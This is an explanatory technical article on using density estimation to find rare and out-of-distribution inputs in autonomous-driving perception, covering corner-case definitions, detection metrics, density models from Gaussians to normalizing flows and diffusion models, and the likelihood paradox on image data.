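# Using density estimation to find rare and anomalous events in autonomous driving and other safety-critical perception

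## What makes a road scene rare, and what a density score is meant to do

Density estimation is the branch of statistics that uses a sample to estimate how concentrated data are in each region of the space of possible values. Engineers of self-driving vehicles use it to look for objects, scenes and manoeuvres that appear so rarely in their recordings that the vehicle's software has had little chance to learn them. That software relies on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and perform best on what appears often in those examples.

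A few examples give an idea of what a perception system handles badly. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) ranked the labelled vehicles in a public dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Among the rarest were a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp and some ducts sticking out of a vehicle. Pedestrians in Halloween costumes are a similar case. In *WOD-E2E*, another Waymo team, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), searched for difficult scenes and found a flock of birds, a falling scooter and furniture on the road. Scenes of the kind they were looking for made up about 0.03% of the distance in a test on 6.4 million miles of driving logs.

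### Why a list of known objects runs out

Perception networks start from a list of classes, but a car can meet objects that are not on it. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, has 19 classes for evaluation, among them road, pole, sky, rider, car and bicycle. A segmentation network trained on it assigns every pixel to one of these classes and has no option for "none of these". Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* that even an unknown object therefore ends up in a known class, and that modern networks tend to be overconfident about it.

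Adding classes to the list helps less than one would hope. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) collected 100 street images containing 26 types of object outside the Cityscapes classes. These include elephants, a tent and a piano, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023). Adding a piano class would not help the network recognise a wardrobe. A catch-all class for everything else has the same problem, because the network has to learn it from examples, and those cover only the kinds of unusual things people have already encountered. Even with a complete list, the network can still fail on rare examples within a class, such as a pedestrian dressed as a ghost or a flatbed trailer in the vehicle class.

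Researchers have tried sorting surprises, which the field calls corner cases, by level instead of by object. The levels in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) range from faulty pixels, through changes of weather or place, unknown objects and odd arrangements of familiar ones, to events that unfold over several frames. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) still groups corner cases in much the same way. Such schemes are useful for organising tests, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that they rest on examples and ignore what a given dataset contains. They note that an earlier scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision work only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case as an input whose density in the training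 data is close to zero.

### Density, likelihood and feature space

A density is the share of the data per unit of space near a given value. Suppose 96 of every 100 vehicles in a dataset are between 3 and 7 metres long, evenly spread, and the other 4 are evenly spread between 7 and 27 metres. The density is then 0.24 per metre in the lower range and 0.002 per metre in the upper one, so it is 120 times as high for a 5-metre car as for a 15-metre truck. A density changes with the unit of measurement and can exceed 1 (0.24 per metre is 240 per kilometre), so it is not a probability. It is useful for comparing inputs measured on the same scale.

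A density model learns such a function from a dataset, usually for inputs with many dimensions. Practitioners loosely call the density it assigns to an input that input's likelihood. They work with the logarithm because the raw values soon become too small or too large to handle. The log-likelihood is −1.4 for the car and −6.2 for the truck. Reversing the sign gives a rareness score of 1.4 for the car and 6.2 for the truck, where higher means rarer.

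Length is one number, but a photograph consists of millions of pixel values, and two photographs of the same van can differ in nearly all of them. A trained network condenses an image, or the part of it around one object, into a shorter list of numbers called features. The space of all such lists is called feature space, and similar things tend to lie close together in it. For example, a white van in sunshine may lie closer to a blue van in rain than to a flatbed trailer. An engineer can therefore measure density among features instead of among pixels, and this choice strongly affects what gets scored as rare.

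### Rare, unfamiliar, hard and dangerous

People call a road scene "rare" when they mean at least five different things, and a density score measures only one of them.

A scene is rare in the world if few drives contain it, but it can still be common in a dataset. Few drives encounter furniture in the road, yet debris is one of the largest categories in the dataset that Xu and colleagues released, which consists of 4,021 clips picked for their difficulty. Objects lying in the road would be routine for a network trained only on those clips.

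Scenes that are common on the road can still be rare in the training data. Night takes up about half of all hours, but 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, were recorded in daytime. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses nuScenes as its reference. It sorts the categories by frequency, treats those that make up the first 80% as normal, and counts the rest, including night driving, as the long tail. Some dataset builders create this kind of rarity on purpose. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a test set whose makers removed every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training data and then scored those three as anomalies.

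Out-of-distribution, or OOD, means that an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, as when a car goes to another country. For a driving system the related engineering term is the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it, for instance dry motorways in Germany by day. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The sign is outside the ODD, though in China it is an everyday object, and it may be perfectly legible and harmless. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is a different case. It belongs to the distribution, and the sample happens to hold little of it. (Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" more broadly and apply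 it to that sign as well, which is worth remembering when comparing papers.)

Some objects are hard to perceive without being rare. A distant car mostly hidden behind a bus may return only a handful of points to the lidar, the laser scanner that measures distance, but any trip through a city will pass plenty of such cars. A flatbed trailer ten metres ahead in good light is rare but easy to see. Jiang and colleagues separate rare from hard on the grounds that more training data helps with an unfamiliar object but does very little for a hidden one. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when more data would reduce the error, and aleatoric when the ambiguity lies in the input itself.

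Danger depends on what may happen next. Schmidt and colleagues class a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car as risky but known. The danger comes from the blocked view and the short time to react, and the data may well contain many such scenes. Bolte and colleagues give the opposite example of an aircraft suddenly entering the top of the image, which no system will have predicted but which hardly ever matters for driving. They define a "corner case" as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict, which excludes many low-density inputs.

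A density score measures how rare a scene is in the training data, given the features the engineer chose. Whether low density also identifies OOD inputs needs testing in each case. There is little reason to expect low density to identify dangerous scenes unless the score uses the positions and motion of objects.

### Sorting recordings and raising alarms

Bolte and colleagues described two uses for such a score, and the distinction still holds. The first is offline, to choose which recorded objects to label. A fleet of vehicles records far more than people can label, and most of it is ordinary driving. Labelling costs grow with the number of tracks (a track is one object followed through a clip), so a team budgets for a fixed number of them. The density model ranks the recorded objects by rarity, and annotators label the rarest first until the budget runs out, as in Waymo's rare example mining.

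A mistake in the search wastes money or time. When an ordinary object ranks near the top, it gets labelled in place of something more useful. The waste can be considerable. When Xu and colleagues searched their logs using rules and a language model instead of a density model, human reviewers kept only 30% of the candidates. Some false finds are still useful. Jiang and colleagues found wrongly drawn annotation boxes among the rarest objects in the Waymo data, and those are worth correcting. Overlooking a rare object is worse, because it stays unlabelled and the next version of the network learns no more about it than the last. Still, the search itself puts nobody at risk, and a later pass may find the object.

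The other use is in a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs or outputs while the system drives and raises an alarm. The monitor uses the score to warn that the current input is unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues mention two typical responses, asking a human operator to step in and switching to a safe fallback mode with reduced performance. Because the monitor receives one input at a time and has only a fraction of a second to respond, it can't wait for a complete list to rank. It must compare each score with a threshold set in advance.

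At ten camera frames a second, a monitor that flags 1% of normal frames raises 360 false alarms an hour, and a car that brakes for each one is a hazard to the traffic behind it. If the monitor misses an anomaly, the car acts on a false picture of the road, perhaps with a sofa classified as road surface. Hodge and colleagues stress that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, so even a correct alarm may not signal danger. However, the makers' assurance no longer applies, because it covered only the conditions they had designed for.

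One score may not work equally well for mining and for raising an alarm. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that detecting OOD inputs and choosing inputs to label have different optimal scores. When the paper compared fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels, their ranking changed with the task. A score that works well for mining therefore still needs to be tested as an alarm.

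### AUROC, FPR95 and average precision

Three metrics appear in nearly every test of a detector, and a small example can explain them. Suppose a detector gives two anomalies scores of 9 and 5, and four normal inputs scores of 7, 3, 2 and 1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The detector gets one of the eight possible pairs here wrong, scoring the anomaly 5 and the normal input 7, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

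FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. With only two anomalies, the detector has to catch both, so the threshold drops to 5. The normal input at 7 is then flagged too, and the FPR95 is one in four, or 25%. Chan and colleagues include FPR95 with safety in mind, because it fixes the share of anomalies that may be missed and measures the resulting false alarms.

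To calculate average precision (AP), we go down the list from the highest score and, at each anomaly, record the share of inputs so far that are anomalies. AP is the average of these shares. Here they are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 3, so AP is 0.83.

If there are a hundred times as many normal inputs, in the same proportions, AUROC and FPR95 don't change, but AP falls to 0.51 because a hundred false detections now rank between the two anomalies. This is why *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) favours precision-based measures where one class is much more common than the other. The imbalance is extreme in road scenes. In the obstacle images that Chan and colleagues published, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels, and random scores would give an AP of about 0.003.

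AP and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. On those same images, a method that repaints the road surface and looks for differences reached an AP of 0.53 with an FPR95 of 47%, while one that regenerates the whole image had an AP of 0.37 but an FPR95 of 5%. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) also notes that metrics based on pixel counts fail to evaluate small anomalies properly. A brick far ahead covers so few pixels that missing it barely changes the result.

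FPR95 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD inputs as positive, as the definitions above do. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. In the toy case, the same scores give an FPR95 of 25% under the first convention and 50% under the second.

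None of the three metrics gives an engineer a usable threshold for raising an alarm. AUROC and AP summarise performance across all thresholds, and FPR95 measures it at a single threshold that can only be found if the anomalies are already known. A detector in a car needs one fixed threshold, and as *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) observes, whoever deploys the detector has to choose it.

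## How a density model is fitted and turned into a rareness score

Engineers usually fit a density model by maximum likelihood. They choose a family of densities, such as all bell curves, and find the member that gives the training data the highest average log-likelihood. The rareness score of a new input is its negative log-likelihood under the fitted model.

A computer can calculate this log-likelihood exactly for some models, but can only estimate or bound it for others. Even when the calculation is exact, the model can describe the traffic badly.

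### A single Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density model is one Gaussian, or bell curve. Fitting it to a single measurement means calculating the mean and standard deviation of the training values. Suppose the vehicle lengths in a set of recordings have a mean of 4.6 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The log-likelihood of a length x is then

log p(x) = −½ ((x − 4.6) / 0.4)² − log(0.4 × √(2π))

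The second part is almost zero here, so a 4.6-metre car scores about 0. A 12-metre truck lies 18.5 standard deviations above the mean, and half of 18.5 squared is 171, so its log-likelihood is about −171, a density of roughly 10⁻⁷⁴ per metre. Trucks are not that rare on any road. The density is so low because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply and 12 metres is far beyond the lengths in the recordings.

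With several features, a covariance matrix replaces the standard deviation and also records how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the mean in standard deviations, corrected for those correlations. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. The log-likelihood equals minus half this square plus a constant, so ranking inputs from largest to smallest distance gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest log-likelihood.

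The correction matters when features are correlated. Suppose length and width have a correlation of 0.8. A vehicle that is two standard deviations above average in both length and width has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. One that is two standard deviations above average in length and two below in width has a distance of 6.3, although each of its measurements is just as far from average.

A Gaussian's log-likelihood can be computed exactly, but its covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of features. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and estimating them well takes a lot of data. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several density models on features from an image classifier. The simplest uses only the variance of each feature and ignores correlations between features.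 It took less than a minute to fit on a laptop processor.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture adds several bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and covariance. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. The first works out how much of each training example belongs to each curve. In a mixture of cars and trucks, a 5.8-metre vehicle might count 92% as a car and 8% as a truck. The second step recalculates every curve from the examples, weighted by those shares. Each round raises the log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the final fit can depend on the starting values. Engineers usually set a minimum variance, because a curve that shrinks onto a single example can push the likelihood towards infinity.

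Someone also has to choose the number of curves. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tried a series of values and picked one using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a high log-likelihood and penalizes each extra parameter. Without the penalty, more curves would nearly always score better on the training data.

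Suppose 96% of vehicles follow the car curve above and 4% follow a truck curve with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. At the truck's length of 12 metres, the truck curve has a density of 0.121 per metre. Multiplying this by the curve's 4% weight gives 0.0048, and the car curve adds practically nothing. The truck's log-likelihood is therefore about −5.3, compared with −0.04 for a 4.6-metre car.

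Both models rank the truck as rarer than the car, but the truck's rareness score drops from 171 under the first to 5.3 under the second. A single Gaussian fitted to the mixed traffic would have a mean of about 4.8 metres and a standard deviation of 1.2, and would give the truck a score of 19. An alarm threshold of 20 would catch the truck under the first model and miss it under the other two. Changing the density model therefore requires setting the threshold again.

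For less obvious pairs, the choice of model can even change which vehicle is rated rarer. A 7-metre van is longer than most cars but short for a truck. The original Gaussian gives it a log-likelihood of −18, which makes it look far more ordinary than the 12-metre truck. The mixture gives it −6.0, slightly below the truck's −5.3, because its length falls in the gap between the two groups.

### Kernel density estimates and nearest neighbours

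A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, often a Gaussian, on every training example and averages them. The only parameter to fit is the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, and it has a large effect in regions with few examples. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 vehicles, one of them an 11.5-metre truck and the rest much shorter. A 12-metre truck then gets a log-likelihood of −7.6 with a bandwidth of 0.5 metres, but −18 with a bandwidth of 0.1 metres. A common way to choose the bandwidth is to hold back some of the data and keep the value that gives the held-back data the highest likelihood.

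The resulting log-likelihood is exact for the chosen bandwidth. Most of the computation happens when scoring, because a plain implementation must compare each new input with every stored example. The method also works less well as the number of features grows, because even a large dataset then leaves most of the feature space empty.

Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance r from the input to its k-th closest training example. A ball of radius r around the input contains k examples, and its volume in d dimensions is proportional to r to the power d, so the estimated density is proportional to k divided by r to the power d. With k fixed, a larger r means a lower estimated density, so r alone is enough to rank inputs by rareness. The estimate is not a true density, because its total over the whole space is infinite, but a ranking doesn't require one. Järve and colleagues count both this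 distance and the Mahalanobis distance as stand-ins for density.

Some similarity scores do not measure density. Keser and colleagues include one that averages the cosine similarity between a new image's features and those of all training images. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two feature lists. Suppose the training images form two equally large clusters whose directions are at right angles. An image in the empty gap halfway between them has an average similarity of 0.71, so it scores as more familiar than an image in the middle of a cluster, which has an average of 0.5.

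### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow learns an invertible map from the data to a simple base distribution, usually a Gaussian centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. If the map sends an input x to a point z, the log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|

The first term is the log-density of z under the base distribution. It is low when the map sends x far from that distribution's centre. The second term corrects for how the map stretches or squeezes space.

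The single Gaussian for vehicle length is a simple flow, with z = (x − 4.6) / 0.4. It maps the 12-metre truck to z = 18.5, where the base distribution has a log-density of −172.0. An interval of 0.01 metres in vehicle length becomes 0.025 units of z and holds the same share of vehicles, so the density per metre is 2.5 times the density per unit of z. Adding log 2.5, or 0.9, gives −171.1, the same score as before. With several features, the derivative dz/dx, which is 2.5 here, becomes the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how each output changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map scales a small volume around x.

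Training adjusts the network to raise the sum of the two terms over the training data. The second term keeps the network from maximising the first by sending every input to the centre of the Gaussian, since that would shrink all volumes to zero and drive the second term to minus infinity. Jiang and colleagues trained their flow with this objective on the features of detected vehicles.

The difficulty lies in the determinant. For an arbitrary network with D inputs, the cost of calculating it grows with the cube of D. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, got around this by building the map from coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

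y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The first part of the input, x₁, passes through unchanged. Two neural networks, s and t, use x₁ to compute how to scale and shift the second part, x₂. Suppose x₂ is the single number 3 and the networks return s = 0.5 and t = −1. The scale factor is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so y₂ = 3 × 1.65 − 1 = 3.95. To undo the step, the layer computes the same s and t from the unchanged x₁, adds 1 to y₂ and divides by 1.65. It never has to invert the networks, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes.

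The determinant also becomes easy to compute. Because y₁ does not depend on x₂, the Jacobian has only zeros above its diagonal, and the determinant of such a matrix is the product of the diagonal entries. Its logarithm is the sum of the outputs of s, or 0.5 in the example. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the amount of computation now grows only in proportion to the number of transformed values. One layer leaves half the input unchanged, so designers stack many layers and alternate which half they transform. The log-determinants of the layers add up, and the total log-likelihood is exact.

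### Continuous flows

Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *FFJORD*, replaced the stack of layers with continuous motion. A point starts at z₀ in the base distribution and moves with a velocity f(z, t), which a neural network computes, until it arrives at x. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p(z₀) − ∫ Tr(∂f/∂z) dt

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it gives the rate at which the flow expands the volume around the moving point. The minus sign is there because this expansion lowers the probability density. In the earlier formula, expansion raises the density because the map runs in the opposite direction, from the data to the base distribution. To score an object, a numerical solver starts at x, follows the motion back to z₀ and adds up the trace along the way.

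This design removes the restrictions on the network, but computing the trace exactly still takes about as much work as evaluating the network D times. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore estimate the trace with a method from the statistician Hutchinson, which multiplies the matrix on both sides by a random vector with zero mean and unit variance. The average result equals the trace. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has a trace of 5. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give estimates of 10 and 0, which average to 5.

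This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and the noise could swap the ranks of two objects with similar scores. Grathwohl and colleagues used it for training but reported test results with the exact trace, except on two image datasets where the exact trace took too much computation. On those datasets, the estimator added a variance of less than 0.0001 to the validation log-likelihood. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) replaces Hutchinson's method with a less noisy one, which speeds up training, and also uses the exact trace to evaluate densities. The exact trace is usually practical for ranking recorded objects by a short list of features.

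The choice of flow also affects how well the model fits the gaps between groups. In two-dimensional tests, Grathwohl and colleagues found that Glow, a flow made of discrete layers, had trouble with the low-density regions between clusters, while FFJORD could model them. A rare object may well lie in such a gap, like the 7-metre van. FFJORD also reached a higher test likelihood than Real NVP on all five tabular datasets in the comparison, but it was slower than competing methods. Jiang and colleagues chose FFJORD to model their vehicle features.

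### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. The likelihood of an input is an average over every possible code, weighted by how common each code is, which takes too much computation to calculate. Training instead raises a lower bound on the likelihood. This bound is a measure of reconstruction accuracy minus a penalty for how far the codes for an input are from a simple base distribution.

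The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood varies from input to input, so a rareness score based on the bound can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose two objects have log-likelihoods of −10 and −12, with gaps of 5 and 1. Their bounds are −15 and −13, so the more common object appears rarer. The gap is small when the encoder accurately estimates which codes could have produced the input, but training doesn't ensure this accuracy for an unfamiliar object.

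Diffusion models start out with the same limitation. To train one, Järve and colleagues mixed each list of image features with varying amounts of random noise and trained a network to predict the noise from the mixture. The average squared error of these predictions yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

A diffusion model's predicted noise, divided by the noise level and with its sign reversed, estimates the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The probability-flow equation uses this direction to move a data point towards pure noise along a path with no randomness, while matching the diffusion process's distribution at every noise level. This makes the diffusion model a continuous flow, so FFJORD's trace calculation applies. Järve and colleagues solved the equation in 50 steps and estimated the trace with Hutchinson's estimator. They call the result exact up to the accuracy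 of the calculation.

The estimators also differ in how much work it takes to score one input, which matters most in a runtime monitor.

| Estimator | Work to score one input | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | One distance calculation | Exact |
| Gaussian mixture | One distance calculation per curve | Exact |
| Kernel density estimate | Comparison with all stored examples | Exact for the chosen bandwidth |
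| Nearest neighbour | Search through stored examples | None, only a stand-in |
| Flow with coupling layers | One pass through the network | Exact |
| Continuous flow | Dozens of network evaluations or more | Exact up to solver error if the trace is exact |
| Variational autoencoder | One pass through encoder and decoder, or several | Lower bound |
| Diffusion model | Many network evaluations | Lower bound, or near-exact through the probability-flow equation |

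The computation needed for fitting varies just as widely. On the features of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Järve and colleagues needed about a minute to fit a Gaussian mixture on a laptop and about 200 minutes to train the diffusion model on a data-centre graphics card. The extra computation doesn't guarantee a better detector. On the largest of their three benchmarks, the plain Gaussian beat the diffusion model's likelihood.

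### When low density is the best possible test

All these scores assume that an anomaly will have a low density. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1993), which studied a neural network that monitored oil pipelines, treated detection as a choice between two distributions, with density p_in(x) for normal inputs and p_out(x) for anomalies. If both were known, the best test would flag an input whenever the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) exceeded some threshold c. The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) guarantees that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more anomalies.

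The proof compares the ratio test with any other test that has the same false-alarm rate. Apart from the inputs that both tests flag, there is a region A that only the ratio test flags and a region B that only the other test flags. Both regions contain the same share m of the normal inputs, because the false-alarm rates are equal. The anomaly density is more than c times the normal density throughout A and at most c times the normal density throughout B, so A contains at least c × m of the anomalies and B contains at most c × m. The ratio test therefore detects at least as many anomalies as the other test.

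If anomalies are equally likely everywhere in a bounded region that contains the normal data, p_out(x) is a constant u. The ratio is u / p_in(x), which exceeds c exactly when p_in(x) is less than u / c. Under this assumption, flagging low-density inputs is the best possible test, and the engineer needs no examples of anomalies to run it.

Bishop derived the rule as the decision that minimises expected error. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, derived it from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and Järve and colleagues extended it to AUROC. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-alarm rate, so a test that catches the largest share at every false-alarm rate also has the largest AUROC.

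Low density is the best test for anomalies if they are spread uniformly, but a uniform spread isn't necessary. The ratio of anomaly density to normal density only has to rise whenever the normal density falls. This happens, for example, when normal values follow a Gaussian and anomalies follow a wider Gaussian with the same centre.

A rareness score can fail completely even when the density model is perfect. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) considers normal data from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and anomalies from a narrower Gaussian with the same mean. If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the score's AUROC is only 0.06, far worse than chance, because they cluster where the normal density is highest. Similarly, a monitor that measured only vehicle length would miss an overturned car, which is still about 4.6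 metres long. A better estimate of the density of lengths would not help.

Whether anomalies are uniform also depends on how one measures the inputs. Järve and colleagues point out that a simple transformation that keeps all values in the same order can turn a high-density point into a low-density one. In the mixture of cars and trucks, a 9.5-metre truck has a slightly higher density than an 11-metre truck, but if the engineer records the logarithm of length instead, the 11-metre truck has the higher density. The ratio of the two densities avoids this problem because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor. The ratio is still limited for safety work because it doesn't account for the perception network's errors. Paplhám and colleagues note that the optimal OOD score does not depend on the loss of the prediction task.

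In practice nobody knows p_out, so Scott and Blanchard suggest learning from a second, unlabelled collection that contains some anomalies. A classifier trained to tell the normal collection from the unlabelled one ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal ratio, whatever the anomalies look like. This is difficult with driving logs because anomalies are so scarce. If 3 in 10,000 scenes are anomalous, then even an input 100 times as dense among anomalies as among normal scenes is only 3% denser in the unlabelled collection, and a classifier would need a great deal of data to detect that difference.

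Most detectors model only the normal data. *FLatS* (2023) points out that distance-based methods that do this implicitly assume anomalies are uniformly distributed. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that using the likelihood as a score is equivalent to training a classifier to separate the normal data from uniform noise. For camera images, uniform noise over the pixels looks like television static, which has little in common with a real anomaly such as a sofa on the motorway.

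## Why likelihoods computed on raw images can fail

In October 2018, two teams reported that density models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. A monitor that flags low likelihoods would have missed nearly all the house numbers. This result became known as the likelihood paradox, and researchers still disagree about its cause. Each proposed explanation suggests a different fix, so anyone who plans to score camera images this way needs to know which explanations the evidence supports.

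### The house-number experiments

Both teams used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and then computed likelihoods for test images from both datasets. They did the same with FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

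They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in an image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Test images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is only 1.075 bits per value, but it adds up to about 3,300 bits (2,290 nats) over a whole image.

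The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted higher, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. It was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. Real NVP, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, all showed the same ordering. In the reverse experiment, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

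*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same effect. Its Glow model had an AUROC of 0.075 for detecting SVHN, far worse than chance. The same model detected random noise perfectly and reached 0.938 on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images. Good detection of one kind of anomaly is therefore weak evidence that a model will detect another.

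In a side experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. This may be their most worrying result for a camera monitor. If a model trained on road scenes behaves the same way, it would rate a frame from a covered lens as more normal than any road scene.

### Simple images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to SVHN's lower contrast. Its pixel values have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10's but vary less. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the variances summed over each colour channel are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The SVHN images are therefore concentrated in the middle of the region that the CIFAR-10 images occupy.

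To test this, the team built a version of Glow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere, so that the determinant in the flow's formula cannot favour any image. SVHN still scored higher. For this restricted flow, they derived an approximate formula for how far the average log-likelihood of SVHN exceeds that of CIFAR-10:

gap ≈ (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the base distribution, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the differences in variance between the datasets. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network learns. The formula assumes equal means, holds only near the centre of the data and does not apply to the ordinary Glow model. In a direct test, however, fading the images towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, which supports the formula's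 explanation.

Entropy gives a more general account. The entropy H of a distribution is its average negative log-density, which is low when the data are concentrated. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022) for normal data P, anomalies Q and a density model p:

average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

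Detection by low likelihood requires the model to give anomalies a lower average log-likelihood than normal images. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p) measures how poorly the model p describes the anomaly distribution Q, and is zero for a perfect match. Because the model describes anomalies poorly, this divergence is large and lowers their average log-likelihood, but a low anomaly entropy H(Q) raises it and can outweigh that effect.

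In the earlier Gaussian example, the normal data have a standard deviation of 1, and the anomalies have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. With a perfect model, KL(Q‖p) is 1.81, KL(P‖p) is 0 and the difference in entropy is −2.30. The total is −0.49, so anomalies score about half a nat higher than normal values on average. In an image made up of 3,072 independent values like this, these differences add up to about 1,520 nats.

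### Flows learn local pixel patterns

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) found that flows with coupling layers learn local pixel correlations, along with general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a model can greatly increase likelihood by learning these correlations. A horse's flank and a painted door both consist mostly of smooth patches and edges, so a flow trained on horses also assigns high likelihood to images of doors. Changing the coupling layers to push the flow towards the content of the images improved detection.

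This explains why a simple image from an unfamiliar dataset can be easy for the model. But coupling layers can't be the only cause, because PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder gave the same ordering without them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in the Diffusion Transformer, a much larger image generator of a different type, trained on ImageNet. When the researchers added noise to close-up pictures of textures, the model often restored them accurately although it had never trained on them. The model's noise-prediction loss failed badly as a rareness score on the textures but worked fairly well on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. The loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood, so this is weaker evidence about exact likelihoods than the Glow experiments provide.

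### High density and typical samples

In a space with many dimensions, samples can almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has a log-density of −½r² plus a constant at distance r from the mean. For a random sample, r² averages 3,072, so the log-density is about 1,536 nats higher at the mean than at a typical sample. Yet samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the mean, and nearly always between 53 and 58.

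The difference arises because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows in proportion to r to the power 3,071. The log-density is 286 nats higher in a shell at radius 50 than in one of equal thickness at 55.4, but the inner shell has so much less volume that a sample is about 10¹³ times less likely to land in it.

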